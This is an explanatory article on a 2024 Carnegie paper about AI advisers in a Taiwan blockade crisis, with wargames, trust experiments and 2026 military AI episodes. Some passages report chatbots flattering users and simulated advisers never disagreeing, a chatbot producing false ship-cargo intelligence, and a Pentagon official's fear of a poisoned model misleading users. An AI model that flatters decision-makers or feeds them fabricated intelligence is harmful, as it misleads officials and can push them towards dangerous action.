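# Chivvis and Kavanagh's 2024 Carnegie Paper on AI in National Security Crises

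## The paper and its Taiwan blockade exercise

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024) is a short article by Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh about what might change if the US president's top security advisers had an advanced AI system in their meetings. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published it on 17 June 2024 through its American Statecraft Program. The article draws on a workshop for which Chivvis and Kavanagh wrote a hypothetical crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They asked experts on technology and on the region how AI would affect the decisions that followed.

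Chivvis and Kavanagh examined four ways AI could affect decision-making in a crisis. It could slow decisions down, because advisers would have to check and interpret its output and sort real information from fake. It could break up groupthink (the tendency of a group under pressure to settle on one view without testing alternatives), or make it worse if everyone deferred to the AI. It could add to the power of whichever agency built and owned the system, most likely the Department of Defense. And it could deepen misperceptions of what another state intends, is doing or can do, because nobody could be sure whether a person or a program had chosen that state's moves. They recommend training for the officials who would use such systems, and international norms for military AI that would have to include China.

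Chivvis directs the American Statecraft Program and was previously the US national intelligence officer for Europe. Kavanagh was a senior fellow in the program. Before Carnegie she worked at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, where she and Michael Rich wrote *Truth Decay* (2018), a study of the shrinking role of facts in American public life. She has since moved to Defense Priorities, a think tank that argues for a more restrained US military policy. Both authors come from foreign policy analysis, and they stipulate the AI's abilities and write mostly about meetings, agencies and signals between states.

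### Some background

The National Security Council advises the US president on questions that span diplomacy, intelligence and military force, but the president makes the decisions. Under the National Security Act of 1947, as amended, its members include the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is the council's military adviser, and the director of national intelligence is its intelligence adviser. Chivvis and Kavanagh mention only the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman. Much of the work happens in a Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the same departments debate options before the council considers them.

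A blockade is the use of ships, aircraft, mines or missiles to stop traffic reaching or leaving a territory. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and much of its food, so a blockade could cripple the island without an invasion. No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan, but in the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 Congress declared that any attempt to settle the island's future by force, or even by boycott or embargo, would be of grave concern to the United States. In a blockade, Washington would have to choose between letting Taiwan's stocks run down and sending ships through, which would leave China to decide whether to fire on them. Because waiting is itself a choice, with consequences that worsen every week, a blockade is a good scenario for studying how fast a government can make decisions.

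A decision-support system is software that gathers information or recommends actions while a person keeps the final decision. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish it from automated self-defence, in which a machine could itself begin hostilities. US combatant commands around the world already use AI decision-support tools such as the Maven Smart System, according to *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. The paper's AI adviser would be a very ambitious system of this kind. It would be used in top-level meetings to propose courses of action and predict their consequences.

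A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a kind of AI trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next in a sequence. This training enables it to answer questions and draft plans. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not specify that their AI adviser is a language model, though the most similar experiments of the period all used language models.

### What happened in the workshop

In the blockade scenario, Chivvis and Kavanagh also gave their experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain the likely consequences of each. The experts first wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human specialists present. They treated the assistant as one more source of advice, and they still needed reasons to trust it.

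The scenario also included a false video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Chivvis and Kavanagh were as interested in the public's reaction as in the officials'. A convincing fake could lead the public to press Congress for a tougher response, and that pressure might continue even after the video was proved false.

The exercise then introduced intelligence indicating that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and taken humans out. A government might do this deliberately and let it be known, as a form of hands-tying, making a threat credible by giving up the ability to back down. The intelligence made China's intentions very hard for the experts to read, because they could not tell whether a given move came from a person or a machine.

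Only a handful of sentences in the article report what the experts did or said. They asked about the assistant, wanted to hear from the humans too, and struggled to interpret the adversary. One compared the AI to having Henry Kissinger in the meeting. Most of the rest is inference by Chivvis and Kavanagh, drawing on earlier political science. In the passage on agencies, they argue that the departments with the most money will probably build the best systems, and that a system will probably carry the assumptions of whoever built it. That may well be right, but the passage includes no evidence from the workshop.

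Chivvis and Kavanagh do not name the experts or say how many took part or how long the session lasted. The exercise used no real AI system and had no comparison group working through the same blockade without AI. They call the work an "initial survey", which is fair.

A workshop like this can reveal plausible mechanisms. When experienced people received advice from a machine, they first questioned the machine, which suggests one way AI could slow decisions. But the workshop cannot show how often this would happen, or whether the time lost would exceed the time saved elsewhere. A council without AI also spends time arguing about its sources. In addition, the assistant was imaginary and had no track record or documentation, so the experts' questions about how it worked did not yet have answers. Officials who had used a real system every day for a year might ask far fewer questions, which could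 be good or bad.

### Two wargames with real models

In December 2023, six months before the article came out, George Mason University ran a game that put a real model in the council's place. Jaffer and Jones describe the game in *Artificial Instinct* (2024). Two Deputies Committees handled the same crisis at the same time. One had nine human players, including former officials, as deputies from State, Defense, Treasury and other agencies. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played all nine roles in the other, with no special training. A team of university staff played China and responded to each committee separately, over three turns of about forty minutes.

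The game opened with Chinese vessels harassing an American destroyer, the USS Barry, which had broken down near the Taiwan Strait. China then blocked trade routes and jammed communications, while cyber attacks cut Taiwan's internet access. The human committee authorised lethal force to reach the Barry if milder measures failed. When the trade routes closed, the players remembered the "Tanker War" of the 1980s, in which the US Navy escorted oil tankers through the Persian Gulf, and they threatened to reflag merchant ships as American and escort them through the strait. In the last turn they ordered the escorts to begin if China kept the strait closed. GPT-4 recommended high-level talks, stronger cyber defences and sanctions on a few Chinese commanders, but it never proposed using the navy to keep the strait open.

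China backed down against the humans, but when it faced GPT-4 it kept up the blockade and invaded Kinmen and Matsu, two small groups of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an attack on Taiwan itself.

This striking result comes from a single game. The China team consisted of Americans, and the organisers had not fully separated it from the human committee's discussions, so its members had some chance to hear for themselves how serious the humans were. GPT-4's advice was also not always cautious. Late in the game, it recommended preparing a rapid military response around Kinmen and Matsu, which the human players had written off as indefensible, but by then the China team had largely made up its mind.

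The less dramatic findings are more relevant to the idea of an AI adviser. GPT-4 produced long, orderly lists that covered things the humans had missed, including evacuation plans, humanitarian aid for Taiwan and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda. In debriefs, the human players indicated that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI had suggested them. GPT-4 was also unreliable. When asked to rank goals for each of the nine deputies, it did so for four in the first turn and for none at the start of the second. The staff chose not to repeat the questions, so it is unclear whether asking again would have fixed the problem.

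*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human players with language models on a much larger scale, using 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author, had written the scenario that George Mason adapted. The players again advised the president, but the crisis involved an American carrier group facing a crowd of Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, they chose a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as accurate and its crew as well trained. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to respond to a China that was randomly assigned to be either looking to escalate or content with the status quo. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with 80 simulated games per configuration.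 In each one, the model wrote out a six-person team's discussion and then its choices.

The models' choices of individual actions were fairly similar to the experts'. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts', GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. The lack of a significant difference does not prove agreement, particularly with only 48 human teams. The count also treats every action as equally important, although some matter more than others. GPT-3.5 was closest to the experts by this count, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels. It also did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

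The simulated discussions were poor. The imaginary advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, and this "farcical harmony" persisted even when the researchers instructed the models to have them debate. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team chose, but longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices.

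In the Carnegie workshop, the experts' first instinct was to ask about the AI system. Lamparth and colleagues told their human teams how accurate a weapon was and how well its crew had trained, but neither fact had a measurable effect on the teams' decisions, though China's posture did. This suggests that people can ask many questions about a machine and still make the decision they would have made without the answers. However, a weapon differs from an adviser, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

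The results of the two wargames seem to conflict on whether language models are too soft or too aggressive. The difference depends partly on which action is considered. In the first move of the larger study, all three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to favour letting the AI weapon pick targets. The results also depend on the model, the wording of its instructions and the actions available. The findings concern models from 2023 and 2024, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Researchers now study newer systems. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for instance, examined how frontier models behave in simulated nuclear crises.

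In both games, the model replaced the human leaders, so neither tested the situation Chivvis and Kavanagh had in mind, in which leaders make decisions with an AI's help. Jaffer and Jones propose the right experiment for the future, in which two human councils face each other and only one uses an AI copilot.

### Reception

The article drew little attention. The Homeland Security Digital Library, an online collection of policy documents, posted a notice, *AI's Role in National Security Crisis Decisionmaking*, that summarises the argument without criticising it and credits the work to Carnegie China, a different part of the organisation. Carnegie followed up on 25 July 2024 with a video, *Is AI the Future of National Security?*, and described the exercise in the blurb as a "simulation". The article uses the more modest word "workshop" and does not describe the moves and outcomes that "simulation"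 suggests. The video also appears on Carnegie China's site, which might explain why the library credited Carnegie China.

No sustained critique or reply seems to have appeared, though scholars do cite the article. One contribution to the special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, which Erskine and Miller introduced in January 2026, cites it twice on groupthink, first for the fear that AI could affect how a group thinks in a crisis and then to support teaching officials about that risk. The contribution does not test whether Chivvis and Kavanagh were right about the danger.

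## Whether AI speeds up or slows down crisis decisions

In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, made the usual case for military AI, that it can speed up commanders' decisions and improve them. Chivvis and Kavanagh quote Hicks and partly agree, since software can process far more material than a staff can in the same time. But they argue that the time saved could easily be lost in a meeting of the president's top advisers.

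Whether AI would speed up a crisis decision depends on which steps take the most time. Suppose a council takes twelve hours to decide, and staff spend two of those hours preparing the options. An AI adviser that prepared them instantly would save at most two hours. If the council then spent three extra hours questioning the adviser's output, it would decide an hour later than it would have without the AI. For a commander working through a list of targets, preparation may be most of the job, so the same software could save most of the time.

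### Where the delay would come from

An AI adviser would sort information but also add to it. A person has to authenticate each prediction or new piece of data and fit it together with everything else, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that the system could raise as many questions as it answers. It also takes longer to compare ten courses of action than three, even if the extra seven are bad.

Officials would also want reasons for an AI system's recommendations, as the experts in the workshop did. A secretary of state can't defend a recommendation to the president by saying that the computer made it. Officials can avoid some of the resulting delay by learning how a system works before a crisis, but they can't check the reasons for a particular recommendation until they receive it.

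China's use of AI would raise more questions, including whether a machine was directing its moves and whether the evidence reaching Washington was real. Chivvis and Kavanagh illustrate the second problem with deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made with AI.

### The false video

China might release a video like the one in the scenario, of Taiwan's president under arrest, to suggest that it had already won.

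Americans who believed the video would be angry, and congressional leaders would immediately face pressure to support a tougher response. Meanwhile, the president's advisers, knowing that China had the technology to fake the video, would be trying to find out whether it was real. They might conclude that it was fake, or ignore it from the start because so much false material already circulates on social media. But the public would still be angry, and even proof that the video was fake might come too late to matter. The president would then have less room to choose a patient response, such as negotiating while Taiwan lived off its stockpiles.

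The same video could therefore both slow deliberation and push the United States towards a harsher response, which means a slower decision is not necessarily a more cautious one.

The push towards harshness seems more certain than the delay. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that weighing the public outcry would probably slow officials down, but an outcry can also hurry a president into acting before the facts are in. The doubt might also be brief, because Taiwan's president could appear live on television within the hour, unless China had cut the island's communications, as it partly did in the George Mason game. If the arrest were real, officials who had learned to discount suspicious videos might lose valuable time by dismissing a true one.

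Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has described this kind of doubt. Defense One (2026) reported his view that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, and that this would make it harder for the United States to "generate that unity of effort" it needs to deter or defend against an attack. His own staff had played pranks with AI fakes that an outsider probably couldn't have spotted. Bradley's impression of a general loss of confidence does not show that a fake video delayed or hardened any particular decision, so that part of the argument remains a plausible prediction.

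### What delay costs

Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that if decisions slow down, the United States could lose the initiative and always be one step behind its adversary. But leaders could also use the time to examine their assumptions and consider options they would otherwise have missed. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the delay might be worth it if it led to better decisions.

The Cuban missile crisis is the classic case for taking time. John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962, and several advisers initially favoured air strikes. Six days later, Kennedy announced a naval blockade. But he had those six days partly because the Soviet Union did not know that the Americans had found the missiles. A blockade of Taiwan would be public from the start, so the US president would have to deliberate while Congress, the press and Beijing waited for an answer.

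The value of the extra time also depends on how the council uses it. The council could improve its decision by using an hour to test the assumption that China will back down, but if it needs that hour to establish that a video is fake, it only gets back to where it was before the video appeared.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran provides large-scale evidence for Hicks's claim. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude within Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven began with computer vision, software that classifies objects in images such as drone footage. Katrina Manson, who wrote the book *Project Maven*, said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that a colonel on the team then pushed for a much broader tool, a shared digital map of the battlefield with AI built in.

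The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated in a video Palantir posted in March how Maven can identify potential targets and queue them for military leaders to consider. Stanley said people had previously done this by hand across eight or nine separate systems. Lyngaas reports in the CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools like Claude sifted through the data and flagged potential targets far faster than people could have.

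Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. They say this was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They also cite Manson's book for a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

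Kane and Chaudhry credit the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 to the Maven program as a whole, rather than to the addition of language models specifically. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, has said that Central Command built a system able to handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that his successor was using the same system in 2026. That system grew out of some fifteen years of work on data analytics and, later, AI. If it could already handle a thousand targets a day, the first day's total is weak evidence of what Claude added. The figures also count different things, since a listed target has not necessarily been struck.

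The war also offers some support for Chivvis and Kavanagh's point about checking. Lyngaas notes that with more data, the military needed more people to review and approve targets. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would keep about seven people busy around the clock, and 5,000 would need about 35. A military headquarters can find 35 reviewers, but the National Security Council can't speed up a decision by adding people, because the president and the same few advisers have to consider the whole problem together.

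The review can also fail. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a US missile hit an Iranian school in late February, killing an estimated 120 children, or at least 168 according to Iranian state media. Citing the Los Angeles Times, The Decoder says investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and military systems that did not share information. When Lyngaas wrote about the strike, it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part in the error. But the case shows that the military can have information that might stop a strike without it reaching the person who approves the strike.

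Chivvis and Kavanagh wrote about how the president and the council decide whether to start, widen or end a war, and none of these figures show how long those decisions took. By the time a commander approves a strike in a campaign like this one, the president has already decided to fight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, but he too was talking about individual strikes. AI could speed up commanders, as Hicks says, and still slow down the council, as Chivvis and Kavanagh argue.

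The two speeds may affect each other, though. If software can produce a detailed strike plan in an hour while diplomats need a week to sound out other governments, the military option will be ready first. A president under pressure to act may find that option hard to ignore.

### The Chinese ship

An incident during the same war is closer to the paper's subject because it could have brought the United States into conflict with China. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

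The report began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified what was on board. With further help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format of an intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains that this familiar appearance apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

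CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that a former senior official saw little difference, describing the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

Commanders acted on the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked harder at the report and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

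The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defense official later told Ornedo that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

The whole account therefore rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and later articles mostly repeat CNN's reporting. The passages of the CNN story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attribute the boarding preparations to only two of the four sources, and the aircraft to one of those two plus another. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source. Boarding a Chinese ship over nonexistent cargo would have caused a serious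 diplomatic incident, but a war would have required further decisions on both sides.

Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of argument, an inspection in a Saudi port with American participation found none. The error was embarrassing and lasted longer than the one in 2026, but the slow diplomacy allowed the two governments to agree on a way to check the cargo. In the 2026 case, according to CNN's sources, the United States was preparing to send armed people aboard to check.

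The incident fits poorly with Chivvis and Kavanagh's prediction of delay. The experts in the workshop knew that their assistant was an AI. The officers who received the ship report apparently did not know that a chatbot had supplied its central claim, so they had no special reason to ask how the system worked. Officials asked questions only when they looked into the report, after forces had begun to move. Council members would at least be likely to scrutinize advice they knew came from an AI, but when lower-level staff use AI, its output can reach the council in an ordinary report under a person's name.

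Militaries often prepare an operation while they are still checking the intelligence, because waiting for certainty could mean losing the ship, and in this case the check came before the boarding. How reassuring that is depends on why officials looked again. If the final review was routine, the system worked, though with little time to spare, but if someone just happened to be suspicious, officials caught the error by luck. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that different parts of the government use different tools with no single standard for verifying AI output.

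The Pentagon's policy favours speed. Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, and it created a board that can waive testing requirements not set in law. Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They expect operators to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who also warns against putting speed ahead of verification. There is usually more time to test a model properly before a crisis than during one. If the department skips that work, officials will have to ask the workshop experts'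 questions during the crisis itself.

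## Groupthink, overconfidence and the power of agencies

Chivvis and Kavanagh thought a slower decision might be worth the wait partly because an AI adviser could break up groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term in 1972 with a study of American foreign policy failures. One of his main cases was the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles. John F. Kennedy's advisers went along with the plan, although some privately doubted it would work. One of the doubters, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, later blamed himself for keeping so quiet in the meetings.

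A council facing a blockade of Taiwan could easily fall into groupthink too, because it would be a small group under great stress, led by a president whose preference everyone was trying to guess.

### Widening the discussion

Suppose the council has almost agreed to send merchant ships to Taiwan under naval escort. An AI adviser could suggest options nobody had mentioned, such as government insurance for shipping companies willing to sail unescorted. GPT-4's extra ideas in the George Mason game, which the human players would probably have considered, offer some support for this.

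The adviser could also "red team" the escort plan by looking for ways an opponent could defeat it. It might point out that China could let the first convoy into Kaohsiung, Taiwan's largest port, and then mine the approaches behind it.

Chivvis and Kavanagh hope that a wider range of options would also counter two common errors of judgement. Anchoring bias means fixating on whatever comes first. If the chairman of the Joint Chiefs opens the meeting with the escort plan, the council may spend two hours on how many destroyers to send without discussing whether to send any. Recency bias means giving too much weight to whatever came last. If a report that one Chinese frigate has turned for home arrives ten minutes before the president decides, it could outweigh a week of reports that China was sending more ships.

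Whether the AI adviser reduces groupthink depends largely on how the council uses it. If everyone sees its list of options first, that list anchors the discussion. Officials may also dismiss its objections because it produces them on request. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people assigned to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking in a group than people who really disagreed.

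Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot, on its default settings, made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. If a president typed in a half-formed preference for escorts, the chatbot might return a well-written case for them. Asking for disagreement may not be enough, since the simulated advisers in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame kept agreeing with one another even when the researchers told them to debate.

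### Deferring to the machine

The workshop expert's comparison of the AI to Henry Kissinger suggests how an adviser could make groupthink worse. Kissinger dominated American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and a junior official would have thought hard before contradicting him. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an intelligence analyst might similarly hesitate to challenge an AI that everyone else considered all-knowing. Under time pressure, even experienced specialists might keep their best ideas to themselves, and the council would then settle on the AI's view.

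This could happen without anyone deferring in the meeting. Defense One also reports on an Air Force Research Laboratory paper warning that wide use of language models can make people think more alike. If staff at five agencies draft their papers with the same model, the council may receive five similar papers and mistake them for five independent judgements.

A council can reasonably follow an AI adviser that is usually right, but the adviser can do harm if officials trust it more than its reliability warrants. They would find that reliability hard to judge, because there are hardly any comparable crises on which to test the system.

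A good record on easier questions could make overconfidence worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people wrongly trusted automation more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officials who had relied on an excellent AI adviser for a year might be the least prepared for its first serious mistake.

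The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine recommends. Chivvis and Kavanagh doubt that this would stop an AI from effectively controlling decisions. Talbert (2026) explains in *The Triage Trap* that one reason is that software can determine which options reach a commander. If an AI adviser cuts twelve possible responses to the blockade down to three, the president can choose freely among those three but never sees the other nine.

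### Experiments on trust

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three friendly airmen. The operators' established practice was to go with the automated settings. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than a human's. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement.

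*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

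People with a moderate background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to switch answers after receiving the AI's input. Their predicted switching rate was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

But switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft, little better than tossing a coin. For someone that unsure, following an AI with "extensive testing and training" is quite sensible.

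Kahn and colleagues distinguished switches to a correct answer from switches to a wrong one. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

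The groups barely differed in algorithm aversion, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures look too high to be a good measure of distrust. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so if the figures measured only distrust, people would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answer.

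The most realistic experiments are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

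That makes rubber-stamping less of a worry, at least among people who know researchers are watching. But approving fewer of the machine's strikes is a mistake only if its information was as good as the officers'. The explanations closed the gap, which also shows that they raised trust. That would be harmful if they were persuasive but the target was wrong.

All three experiments tested individuals on narrow tasks. A cabinet secretary deciding whether to escort ships to Taiwan faces a problem with no known correct answer, and works on it with colleagues and a president. Groupthink could greatly increase the chance that the whole group accepts a bad recommendation. If five advisers each had an 18% chance of accepting one and judged it independently, all five would accept it about once in 5,000 cases, compared with 18% of the time if four of them followed the first.

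The aircraft experiments may also understate how much an AI adviser sways people, because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. A council could do the same by having members write down their preferred course of action before anyone sees the AI's recommendation.

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment closer to the council's situation, testing what makes military personnel trust AI in strategic deliberations during a crisis. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The experiment measured attitudes, though, and people who say they would trust a system with good oversight may behave differently under pressure.

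### Which agency would gain

An AI adviser could also shift power between departments. If the Department of Defense, which has the biggest budget, built the best system, as Chivvis and Kavanagh expect, the system would reflect its assumptions and the council's decisions would lean further towards the military's view of the crisis. In the blockade, a system built on military planning data might give precise estimates of the ships and lives an escort mission would lose, but only a vague estimate of Japan's chances of persuading Beijing to negotiate. Even if every estimate were fair, the council might spend most of its time on the escort mission because it came with precise numbers.

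Funding has followed the pattern Chivvis and Kavanagh expected. The defence budget is more than ten times the State Department's, and *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) describes the Pentagon as spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technologies. A strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) puts that week in September.

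The department's Agent Network is more relevant to the secretary of defense's influence in the council than its chatbot, because two million people using a chatbot for office work don't give the secretary a stronger voice there. MeriTalk reports that the project, unveiled on 25 June 2026, will use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) under human supervision to support operational planning and decision-making. One partner is the command responsible for the Pacific, which would draft the military options for Taiwan.

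The CIA has also begun to use AI to write some intelligence reports, which could shape the council's picture of a crisis before anyone proposes a response. The State Department introduced a chatbot, StateChat, in 2024, mainly for tasks such as drafting, translating and summarising. State employs fewer than 80,000 people, so it could never have as many users as the Pentagon, but a good AI adviser for the secretary of state would need only a small team.

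Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon's rollout changes who has the authority to decide. That is plausible, but the spending and user figures don't show that defence officials have won more arguments in the council because of AI. Even before the rollout, these officials often had the most detailed options because they had a very large planning staff.

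The claim about agencies also assumes that departments develop the systems they own. But the models on GenAI.mil are Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and the State Department can buy from the same companies. Chivvis and Kavanagh note elsewhere that companies lead AI innovation, but they don't apply the point here. A commercial model also may not reflect the Pentagon's outlook. GPT-4, with no special training, was less likely than the human deputies in the George Mason game to use the navy.

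The State Department can't buy the Pentagon's data. The strategy memo lists two decades of operational data among America's core advantages over other militaries, and requires any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI chief to justify the refusal within seven days. A department that adds such data and its own instructions to a commercial model could still end up with a model that favours military options.

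### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The companies that build the models also keep some influence over how the models behave and how customers may use them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over this influence. The strategy memo required models without usage rules that might limit lawful military applications, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

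Defense One reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on a podcast in March that he feared the military could come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool. He also feared that a "rogue developer" might poison the model so that it failed or misled its users when they needed it. Anthropic had concerns about the military too. A company official said Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, and the company learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January raid into Venezuela.

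On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

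The Pentagon was worried about a supplier rather than a rival department, and the court's reasoning could extend to any company that can alter a model after selling it. But the episode also fits Chivvis and Kavanagh's view of the Pentagon as the most powerful agency. President Trump barred the federal government from using Anthropic's products, so a dispute that began over military uses also limited the tools available to diplomats.

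### Training before a crisis

Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend countering misplaced confidence by giving officials hands-on experience with the AI system before a crisis, so that they can use it quickly and know where it works well, where it falls short and why. An official might learn, for example, that the system is good at estimating how long Taiwan's gas will last but poor at predicting whether China's leaders will back down. The training should also cover adversaries' AI systems. A useful exercise would include at least one case in which the system is confident and wrong.

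Chivvis and Kavanagh cite the Biden administration's November 2023 draft guidance on federal use of AI as a sign that the government recognised the need for training. The White House budget office finalised that guidance in March 2024, three months before their article appeared. The final version required training for people operating AI that could affect safety or rights, but it exempted national security systems, so it would not have covered an AI adviser in the National Security Council. In October 2024 a separate framework for national security called for training. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the budget office's guidance with its own, which kept a training requirement and the exemption.

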